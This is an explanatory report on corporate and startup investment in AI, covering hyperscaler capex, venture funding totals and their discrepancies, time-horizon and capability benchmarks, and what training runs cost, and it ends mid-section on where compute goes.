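# Company and startup investment in AI and robotics, and what it shows about near-term progress

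## What counts as investment in AI, and what counts as progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise need human thought. Robotics builds machines that act in the physical world, and AI increasingly controls them. Much of the money in both fields comes from hyperscalers and startups. Hyperscalers are companies that run data centers on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Startups raise money from venture capital funds and other private investors. Some companies in each group are also frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models of their time. Google is one, as are OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as startups.

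People often cite the size of these sums as evidence about the technology itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on the field, makes a mild version of this claim, saying that investment provides "a signal of the technology's broader economic trajectory". A stronger version is that heavy investment today shows that fast progress will follow within one to five years.

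Two separate arguments lead from the money to that conclusion. The first is that money causes progress, because it pays for the computers and researchers that produce better models. The second is that investment is evidence of what informed people expect, because those who know the technology best would not risk so much unless they thought it was about to improve. Either argument can fail while the other holds. Chips work just as well when the investors paying for them are badly informed. A shrewd investor who buys existing shares from another shareholder doesn't fund any research, but the purchase may still be evidence of what that investor knows.

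A model acquires its abilities in training, when computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it fits large amounts of data better or scores higher on practice tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or do a piece of work. A short answer takes little compute, but reasoning at length or working on a task for hours takes far more, as does serving millions of users. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, a developer can train that model on half the chips or use all of its chips to train a better one, so capability can rise without more spending.

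### The measures of money

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last for years. For a hyperscaler, these are mostly chips, servers and the buildings that house them. Capex appears in the news more than any other figure because listed companies report it every quarter and analysts publish forecasts of it. It leaves out researchers' pay. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) describes other problems with the usual figure, the capex forecast for US hyperscalers. The forecast omits private companies and companies outside the United States, and it includes both data centers that American companies build abroad and spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's delivery warehouses. The bank estimates that the $794 billion analysts forecast for 2026 is about $200 billion below AI investment worldwide and about $200 billion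 above AI investment in the United States.

Research and development (R&D) spending covers salaries, experiments and the computing that experiments use. Listed companies generally report it as a running cost but rarely separate AI from their other research. Amazon reports a broader line called "technology and infrastructure" instead. Private companies don't have to publish their R&D spending, so outsiders depend on press reports and estimates. Computing makes up a large part of a frontier developer's costs. Stanford HAI, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 at $16.3 billion, split about evenly between R&D and inference. R&D also overlaps with capex. When a company buys chips for research, the full price appears as capex in the year of purchase, and the same cost is also spread over several years as R&D expense.

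Private investment is money put into companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. Startups and their backers announce the deals, and data firms collect the announcements. The AI Index uses data from one such firm, Quid, and counts AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Its worldwide total for 2025 is $344.7 billion. A few large deals strongly affect the total. Only 28 of 5,505 funding events exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone equals more than a tenth of the total. The count excludes government money, which matters most for China, where state-initiated "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also excludes spending that companies fund from their own revenue.

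The AI Index's broadest figure, corporate investment, came to $581.7 billion in 2025. It combines private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings of shares. Mergers and acquisitions made up $214.4 billion of it. In these deals, the buyer pays the company's previous owners, who may spend the money on anything, and gets a team and a product that already existed. More than a third of the total is therefore poor evidence that money causes progress, though it may still show what the buyers expect. Some deals do not fit any of the four categories. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from the coding startup Windsurf and paid $2.4 billion to license its technology, without acquiring the company.

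A startup's valuation is a price for the whole company, calculated from the sale of a small part. When OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, the new investors received shares worth 40/300, or about 13%, of the company. The $300 billion comes from applying the price of those shares to the whole company, and nobody paid that amount. It is a "post-money" valuation, which means it includes the $40 billion just raised. Valuations usually come from voluntary disclosures by the company or its investors. New investors also often get preferred shares, which give them a prior claim on the money if the company fails, so applying the same price to everyone else's shares can overstate their worth. A valuation can give outsiders some evidence about expectations, but the cash raised is the money the company can spend on computers.

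Purchase commitments are signed obligations to buy chips, computing capacity or energy in future years. Listed companies disclose large ones in the notes to their accounts, and cloud companies report the same contracts as future sales. Commitments exclude planned purchases that a company has not signed for, and they are a poor measure of this year's activity. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI signed a contract with Oracle worth $300 billion over five years, with the first payments due only in 2027. There is also a risk that the buyer may be unable to pay.

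Announced plans are even weaker evidence, because an announcement does not oblige anyone to spend the money. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture to build data centers across the United States by 2029 at a cost of "between $100 billion and $500 billion". Headlines used the upper figure, but the fivefold range shows how little of the sum was settled.

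### Why the totals cannot simply be added

The $581.7 billion figure already includes the $344.7 billion, so adding them counts the same money twice. Neither figure includes hyperscaler capex, but adding capex can also double-count money, though less obviously. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a startup, which pays $600 million of it to a cloud provider, which spends that $600 million on chips. Private investment rises by $1 billion and capex by $600 million, for an apparent total of $1.6 billion, even though investors put in only $1 billion. Adding the startup's R&D expense, where its cloud bill may appear, raises the total to as much as $2.2 billion.

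This is close to how the industry works. Stanford HAI notes that the compute spending frontier developers report goes largely to rented cloud capacity rather than their own data centers. The real overlap is harder to subtract than the one in the example, because a provider usually buys chips before it collects rent and recovers the cost over several years. No published figure gives the amount to subtract. Leases cause a similar problem, since one company may build a data center and another may record its long lease of the same building as capex. Plans and contracts overlap too. Oracle's $300 billion contract is to supply capacity for Stargate, so adding it to the $500 billion plan would count some of the same data centers twice, and adding Oracle's own capex on them would count them a third time.

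Goldman Sachs avoids most of this by counting only capex, across many companies. Besides the hyperscalers, its economists include other listed companies, important private companies whose capex has been reported in the press, and companies abroad. They leave out financial leases where they can. For the US hyperscalers, they count all capex above each company's 2022 level as AI spending. Their total for 2026 is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The AI Index's $581.7 billion is similar only by coincidence, since it is a worldwide figure for a different year and a different kind of investment. By using 2022 as the baseline, the economists assume that the hyperscalers' other spending hasn't changed since then, which is doubtful for a company like Amazon. Still, two cross-checks, one from the profits of companies exposed to the build-out and one from official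 and trade statistics, gave nearly the same total.

### The measures of progress

The first measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives a model the same tasks, six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step: a logistic curve, fitted to the results, predicts the model's chance of success from the time *t* that a task takes a person. The curve can be written as

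P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, and *H* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so the rate on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

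METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best public models now have a horizon of several working days on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on press coverage of the update, puts the current horizon at about a work week. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the current rate.

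The growth rate of AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, is better established than the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's older tasks. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older set had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

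Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth through that easy range made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the rapid doubling of 2026, which happened well above that range.

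Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate. The scale ranks models but does not measure how many times better one is than another, so a 3% higher score does not mean a model is 3% more capable.

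Very small gaps between scores mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure in the later newsletter. A single score also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's separate scores for two subjects, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

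Both measures are biased toward work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in test scores is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because computers can check the answers. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, although the best attempts had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". But public scores can also understate progress, because they leave out models that developers have not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the recent speed-up at Anthropic is clear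 only when its internal models are included.

The third measure, real-world deployment, covers how many organizations use AI systems and robots outside tests, what they use them for, and how well the work turns out. Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as use. In the survey that Stanford HAI cites, 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but the share using AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) at scale was in single digits for nearly every function. The quality of the work can also fall short. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

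There is disagreement about how far deployment trails the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' index scores. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of that gap probably arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and they need far longer than employees who know the code. The same work therefore counts as a longer task on METR's scale than on a company's internal one. It would be surprising if that explained a factor of 33. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

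## Who is spending, how much, and where is the research done?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025 and over four-fifths of what they spent in all of 2024. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled these totals in *Follow the CAPEX* from the companies' quarterly results and earnings calls. The Microsoft figure for the quarter comes from Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. In the table, "guidance" means a company's own forecast of its spending for the calendar year.

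| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Change from a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
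| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from the group's total and the other three companies' figures. Amazon's quarterly figure is not quite comparable with its guidance, because the quarterly figure includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) and the guidance covers only cash spending. The total excludes Oracle, the fifth large hyperscaler.

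Only part of this money goes to AI equipment. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's spending, or about 65%. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending went to technical infrastructure for AI. About 65% of that went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years, and the rest went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. Alphabet will therefore use most of what it buys today within roughly the period that a near-term forecast covers.

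Capex also excludes some AI spending. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion. Its partners are paying for most of the construction, so most of that cost is not in Meta's current capex, even though Meta will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

Guidance for the year rose by about $90 billion between January and October, but it has slipped slightly since July, when Microsoft expected to spend $175 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The cut is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft expects less from AI, but it does show that a company can budget money faster than its suppliers can deliver working machines.

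### What the companies have said about 2027

The four companies expect to spend more next year but have not yet given figures for the year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft's most specific forecast is for the last quarter of 2026, when it expects to spend over $50 billion. Meta's guidance for 2026 implies that it will spend $49 to $59 billion in that quarter, well above its previous record. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The companies' guidance implies that they will spend about $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or $820 to $900 billion a year at that rate. Reaching $1 trillion would therefore require further growth, but not an extraordinary amount.

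Some of the future spending is already under contract. Alphabet reported $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that have not begun and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total at $1.08 trillion, extending past 2031. That equals more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, though it also covers energy and stock for the chips that Alphabet sells to others.

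Executives mostly justified the plans by pointing to customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", and the company said AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald also counted each company's mentions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and found none from Amazon or Alphabet. Statements to shareholders are limited evidence of what executives believe, but these forecasts make sense if demand for existing kinds of AI keeps growing, even if the models don't become much more capable.

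### Startup funding

AI startups have raised money on nearly the same scale. Crunchbase, a company that tracks startup deals, counted $440 billion of venture funding for startups of all kinds worldwide in 2025, and $510 billion in the first half of 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). The previous record for a half-year was $375 billion, in late 2021. The third quarter of 2026 added $159 billion. After revisions, the nine-month total is $679 billion, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026, *资本即产能*).

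AI companies received most of the venture funding in the first three quarters of 2026. Their share was about 80% in the first quarter, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Crunchbase data, over 70% in the second and 64% in the third. Crunchbase's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 46%, according to Reuters' *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). AI companies raised roughly $490 billion over the three quarters of 2026. CB Insights, a rival data firm, puts the figure at $495.5 billion out of $698.3 billion, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The four hyperscalers spent about $515 billion on capex in the same nine months. This overlaps with the venture funding because startups pay hyperscalers for computing.

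The fall from 80% to 64% mainly reflects the timing of a few very large deals, rather than a loss of investor interest. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised about $30 billion in the first and $65 billion in the second. Based on Crunchbase's figures, all other AI companies raised about $90 billion in the first quarter, $80 billion in the second and $100 billion in the third. The International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second. The data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence raised the most, at $5 billion each, and five of the eight companies that raised at least $3 billion were under about four years old.

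Even so, the money is distributed extremely unevenly. Of the 5,505 funding events that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, only 28, or about one in 200, were billion-dollar events, while 4,464 were below $50 million. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of the startup funding that Crunchbase recorded worldwide. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of US venture funding in that half-year, according to PitchBook data reported in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

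CB Insights found that the average startup deal in the first nine months of 2026 was worth $49.8 million, more than double the 2025 figure of $23 million. The median deal, which has as many deals above it as below, rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million, and the number of deals fell by 18%. The record total mainly reflects the decisions of a small group of investors about a few dozen companies, so it is not the collective judgment of thousands of investors.

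### Why the totals for startups differ

Data firms disagree about how much startups have raised. Their worldwide totals for 2026, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| Period | Crunchbase | KPMG | CB Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 305 | 333 | 286 |
| April–June | 205 | 227 | about 220 |
| July–September | 159 | 171 | 187 |
| Nine months | 679 | about 731 | 698 |

KPMG's numbers for the first two quarters are from its *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), and its third-quarter number is from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). CB Insights' first-quarter number is from its *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026), and its second-quarter number is calculated from the 14.8% fall that followed. Two of the columns don't add up exactly because the firms revised earlier quarters.

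CB Insights has the lowest total for the first quarter and the highest for the third, so a broader definition of a startup cannot fully explain the differences. Single deals also greatly affect the totals. CB Insights lists $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter. Crunchbase's largest rounds in that quarter were $5 billion each, so it evidently treated the OpenAI money differently, perhaps as part of an earlier round. This difference explains over a third of the $28 billion gap between their totals.

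The totals differ partly in what they count and which countries they cover. CB Insights includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool, the English football club, which few people would call a startup. PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association publish a total of $515.8 billion for the first nine months, but it covers only American companies. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts AI's share of that total at 82.7%. The figures in KPMG's *Pulse of Private Equity* (2026) come from PitchBook, and KPMG's venture figures probably do too. If so, KPMG's venture total differs from PitchBook's mainly because it covers the whole world.

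Totals also change after publication, in both directions. KPMG first counted $120.7 billion across 7,579 deals for the third quarter of 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *What's new in venture capital* (2025). Three months later its count was $125.6 billion across 9,434 deals, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. Late reports had added over 1,800 deals, most of them small. KPMG lowered its fourth-quarter total from $138.1 billion to the $128.6 billion given in *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026).

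The AI label is less reliable than any of these totals. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at "more than a quarter" of venture funding in 2025, while Crunchbase put it at just under half by the middle of that year. Stanford HAI's $344.7 billion for the same year would be 78% of Crunchbase's total for all startups. That is possible only because Stanford's data firm, Quid, also counts private equity and perhaps classifies more companies as AI. A company that sells accounting software with a chatbot may or may not be counted. All the providers show a steep rise, but its size is best measured with figures from a single provider.

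### Research and computing power

The companies that build the leading models are an even smaller group than the investors. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models from Epoch AI, which selects them by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, or 92%. Universities produced one on their own and five together with companies. OpenAI produced 19 models, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and Elon Musk's xAI five.

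This change was gradual. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry also rose, from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. Universities still contributed substantially between 2014 and 2025. Stanford HAI credits Stanford and Tsinghua universities with 26 notable models each in that period, compared with 191 for Google, 86 for Meta, 59 for OpenAI and 42 for Microsoft.

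A list of models is an imperfect record of research. A university team that invents a training method gets no credit when a company uses it in a famous model, and work on theory or testing rarely puts anyone on the list. Industry's share of useful ideas is surely lower than its 92% share of leading systems, though nobody has a good way to count ideas.

The list also shows that the largest spenders are not always the leading researchers. Amazon has the highest capex of any company, and Microsoft has the third highest. Neither is among the 20 leading organizations for 2025, though the last places went to organizations with a single model. Meta had three models, one fewer than DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company. Amazon and Microsoft have research teams, but much of their computing power serves customers, including frontier developers who rent it.

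Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, based on the maximum number of 8-bit calculations the chip can do per second. Actual performance depends on the task, and Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner. The share measures ownership rather than use. A Microsoft chip that runs an OpenAI experiment counts as Microsoft's, so OpenAI can own little computing power while running one of the world's largest research efforts.

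### Why so few companies do this work

Large fixed costs are the main reason. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If a training run costs $1 billion, a developer with 500 million users needs to recover $2 from each, while a developer with one million users needs $1,000 from each. Research costs more than the final run because it includes experiments that fail. The largest runs now last for more than 100 days and use tens of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), so even a well-funded university cannot pay for one with an ordinary grant.

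Chips are scarce as well as expensive. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. When supply is short, customers that can sign for years of it at once, as Alphabet does, have an advantage. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but they still depend on TSMC.

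Few people have run the largest training projects, and companies publish less of what those people learn. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Hiring someone who built one of the best systems is therefore a quick way to find out how it works, which makes experienced researchers very expensive. Their scarce knowledge also lets them leave and raise money themselves, which works against concentration. For example, Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, and several colleagues founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in 2025 in its first large round, at a valuation of $12 billion.

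Data used to be the most evenly shared input, since anyone could collect text from the web. Developers have now used much of the good public text, and Epoch AI estimates in one set of projections that they will run out between 2026 and 2032. Private data therefore matter more. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see where its model fails, and a rich company can pay experts to write and grade training examples. Mercor, a startup that finds such experts for AI developers, was valued at $10 billion in October 2025.

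None of these advantages is absolute. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Still, groups with small budgets have mostly matched existing models on some tests, which is much easier than building the next one.

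### What startups add

OpenAI and Anthropic are startups only because their shares do not trade on an exchange. OpenAI's $122 billion round was larger than Meta's capital spending for the first nine months of 2026. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and a round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The two companies also make the models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their funding pays for frontier research quite directly, since much of it goes to computing for experiments and training as well as for users.

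Smaller startups can try ideas that a large company has little reason to back. Ineffable Intelligence, a British lab founded by former DeepMind researcher David Silver, is working on systems that learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human text. Etched makes chips specialized for the type of model that now dominates AI, which would lose most of their value if the field moved to another design. Most bets like these fail, but they matter for forecasting because one success could change the methods everyone uses, and total spending is of little help in predicting when that will happen.

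Most AI startups instead build products on other companies' models. Anysphere, which makes the programming assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Gamma, which makes presentations and websites, needed only $68 million. According to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, large corporations have struggled to develop their own AI tools and have often turned to those of startups. PitchBook also warns of crowded markets with "a few winners and many losers". Investment in these startups helps AI spread through the economy, and their customers bring revenue to the frontier developers, but it does little to make the underlying models more capable.

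### How large firms and startups depend on each other

Hyperscalers own stakes in the startups that rent their computers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the startup reorganized in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's percentage will have fallen since then unless it bought enough of the new shares OpenAI has sold. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, even though Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Amazon is another large investor in Anthropic. Dun's digest of venture news, *Sub-$10M Seeds Fueling Agentic AI Infra for Enterprise Security, Compliance, Search*, describes an Amazon investment of up to $25 billion alongside a cloud services agreement worth over $100 billion over a decade.

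Such a deal appeals to both sides. The startup gets cash and, more importantly, a place in the queue for scarce chips. The cloud provider gets a large customer, whose contract helps justify new data centers, and a share of the profit if the startup succeeds. The provider may find the deal worthwhile even if it is unsure whether the startup will beat its rivals. The size of the stake therefore overstates how much the provider would pay for the shares alone.

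Corporate investors now join most of the large funding rounds. Taiwan's Central News Agency reports in *KPMG 2026 Q2創投報告* (2026) that the deals they took part in during the second quarter of 2026 were worth $149.1 billion, about two-thirds of all venture funding that quarter. This figure counts the full value of every round a corporate investor joined, not only the corporate investor's share. If Amazon put $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion would count. 虎嗅网's claim that corporate funds account for 87.9% of American AI venture deals by value very probably counts deals the same way. Nvidia made over $40 billion of AI equity investments in the first four months of 2026. It sells chips to many of the companies it backs, which has led to worries that they are using its money to buy its chips.

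Large companies sometimes want a startup's people more than its shares, as in Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf. Google's license was nonexclusive, so Windsurf could keep selling the same technology, and within days another startup, Cognition, bought what was left of the company. Earlier, in June 2025, Meta led a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and received 49% of the company. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI research. CryptoRank lists the deal among the largest of the year. Unlike Google's deal, it counts as startup funding, although its main effect was to strengthen a hyperscaler.

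Because of these ties, record startup funding and record capex are not independent signs of confidence. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic orders computing from Amazon, and Amazon builds data centers to supply it. If the people who made those decisions have misjudged the technology, both records will reflect the same mistake.

### Google and IBM

People once named Google and IBM together as leaders in AI. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014. Google now ranks second on Stanford HAI's list of notable models by organization for 2025 and first on its list for the years since 2014, while IBM is on neither.

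IBM does not publish its spending on AI, but its accounts give an upper limit. In 2024 it spent about $7.5 billion on all research and development, including mainframes and quantum computers, and less than $2 billion on capital expenditure, compared with about $2 billion every four days at Alphabet's current rate.

IBM puts its AI money into helping other companies use the technology. It sells watsonx, a set of tools for building and supervising AI applications, and fairly small models called Granite, which customers can run on their own machines. Its large consulting business installs such systems. In June 2025 IBM acquired the startup Seek AI and opened a center in New York, Watsonx AI Labs, to work with other startups. In December it agreed to pay $11 billion for Confluent, whose software moves data between applications in real time. IBM can use other companies' frontier models when it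 needs them, and in October 2025 it agreed to build Claude into some of its own products.

Google spends more than IBM mostly because their businesses differ. Google has billions of users and a large cloud division, so it can fill a new data center with its own services or with paying customers. IBM never built a public cloud on that scale and has no comparable consumer service. Its revenue in 2024 was about $63 billion, while Alphabet expects to spend about three times that on capex in 2026. IBM could not have matched that spending even if its managers had been certain that AI would improve quickly. IBM also sells software built on other developers' models, so it gains when those models improve without paying to train them. Its low capex is therefore weak evidence of pessimism about AI.

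## How does money become more capable AI?

Most of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, and the rest goes to data centers. The company can divide the servers' computing power among its own products, its cloud customers and its AI researchers. The researchers use some of their share to test new methods and some for the final training runs that produce the models Google releases. The same capital spending can therefore lead to very different amounts of progress, depending on the price of compute, how much of it goes to research and how good the research is.

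### From dollars to computing power

Compute has grown faster than spending because chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year and the growth in hyperscaler capex at about 70% a year. At those rates, the amount of computing power companies buy would multiply by about 2.2 each year (1.7 × 1.3). In 2025, companies actually installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024, and the world's total stock roughly tripled.

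When many companies want chips at once, though, some of the extra money only raises the price. The hourly rent for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports from a company filing that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second. That included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those of multi-year contracts, so Anthropic's compute probably grew more slowly than its spending.

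### What a training run costs

In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilization is the fraction of their maximum speed that they actually achieve. Take 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days. At 30% utilization, which Epoch AI assumes in a similar calculation, it takes about 39 days. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. With 25,000 chips at 40% utilization, the run takes almost four months.

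Large customers rarely disclose what they pay per chip-hour, but OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill for 2025 allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew during the year from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to about 1.7 million. The average was probably between 900,000 and 1.05 million, depending on when the growth came, so the bill works out at about $1.75 to $2 an hour for each H100. Adding this year's 30% rise in rents gives $2.30 to $2.60. At that rate, the example run's 69 million chip-hours cost about $160 to $180 million.

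Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital expenditure in about two hours. Anthropic spent the same amount on compute and infrastructure in less than two days during the third quarter. Buying 100,000 chips would cost several billion dollars, but the buyer could use them for years, so rent is the better measure of what one run costs.

A run of 10^26 operations is a realistic example for a current model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also notes that outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the same statement, which adds that many of the models used "considerably less". It also reports that Anthropic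 has since clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable and five times that for a successor in 2027. One run of 10^27 operations, or ten runs of 10^26, would cost $1.6 to $1.8 billion at the same rent, which is a little over 4% of a year's compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. Even with such exceptions, final training runs account for little of what frontier developers spend and almost none of what hyperscalers spend.

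### Where the rest of the compute goes

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for auditing how AI companies use their chips, and its categories are a good guide to the possible uses. It separates compute that serves customers from compute that runs safety filters, is used for research, or sits idle as spares and newly delivered racks. It also counts internal inference, which means running models for the company's own purposes. This category blurs the line between training and inference, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times so that the developer can reward the successful attempts, and every attempt is inference. Serving customers can also improve later models if the developer trains on the conversations.

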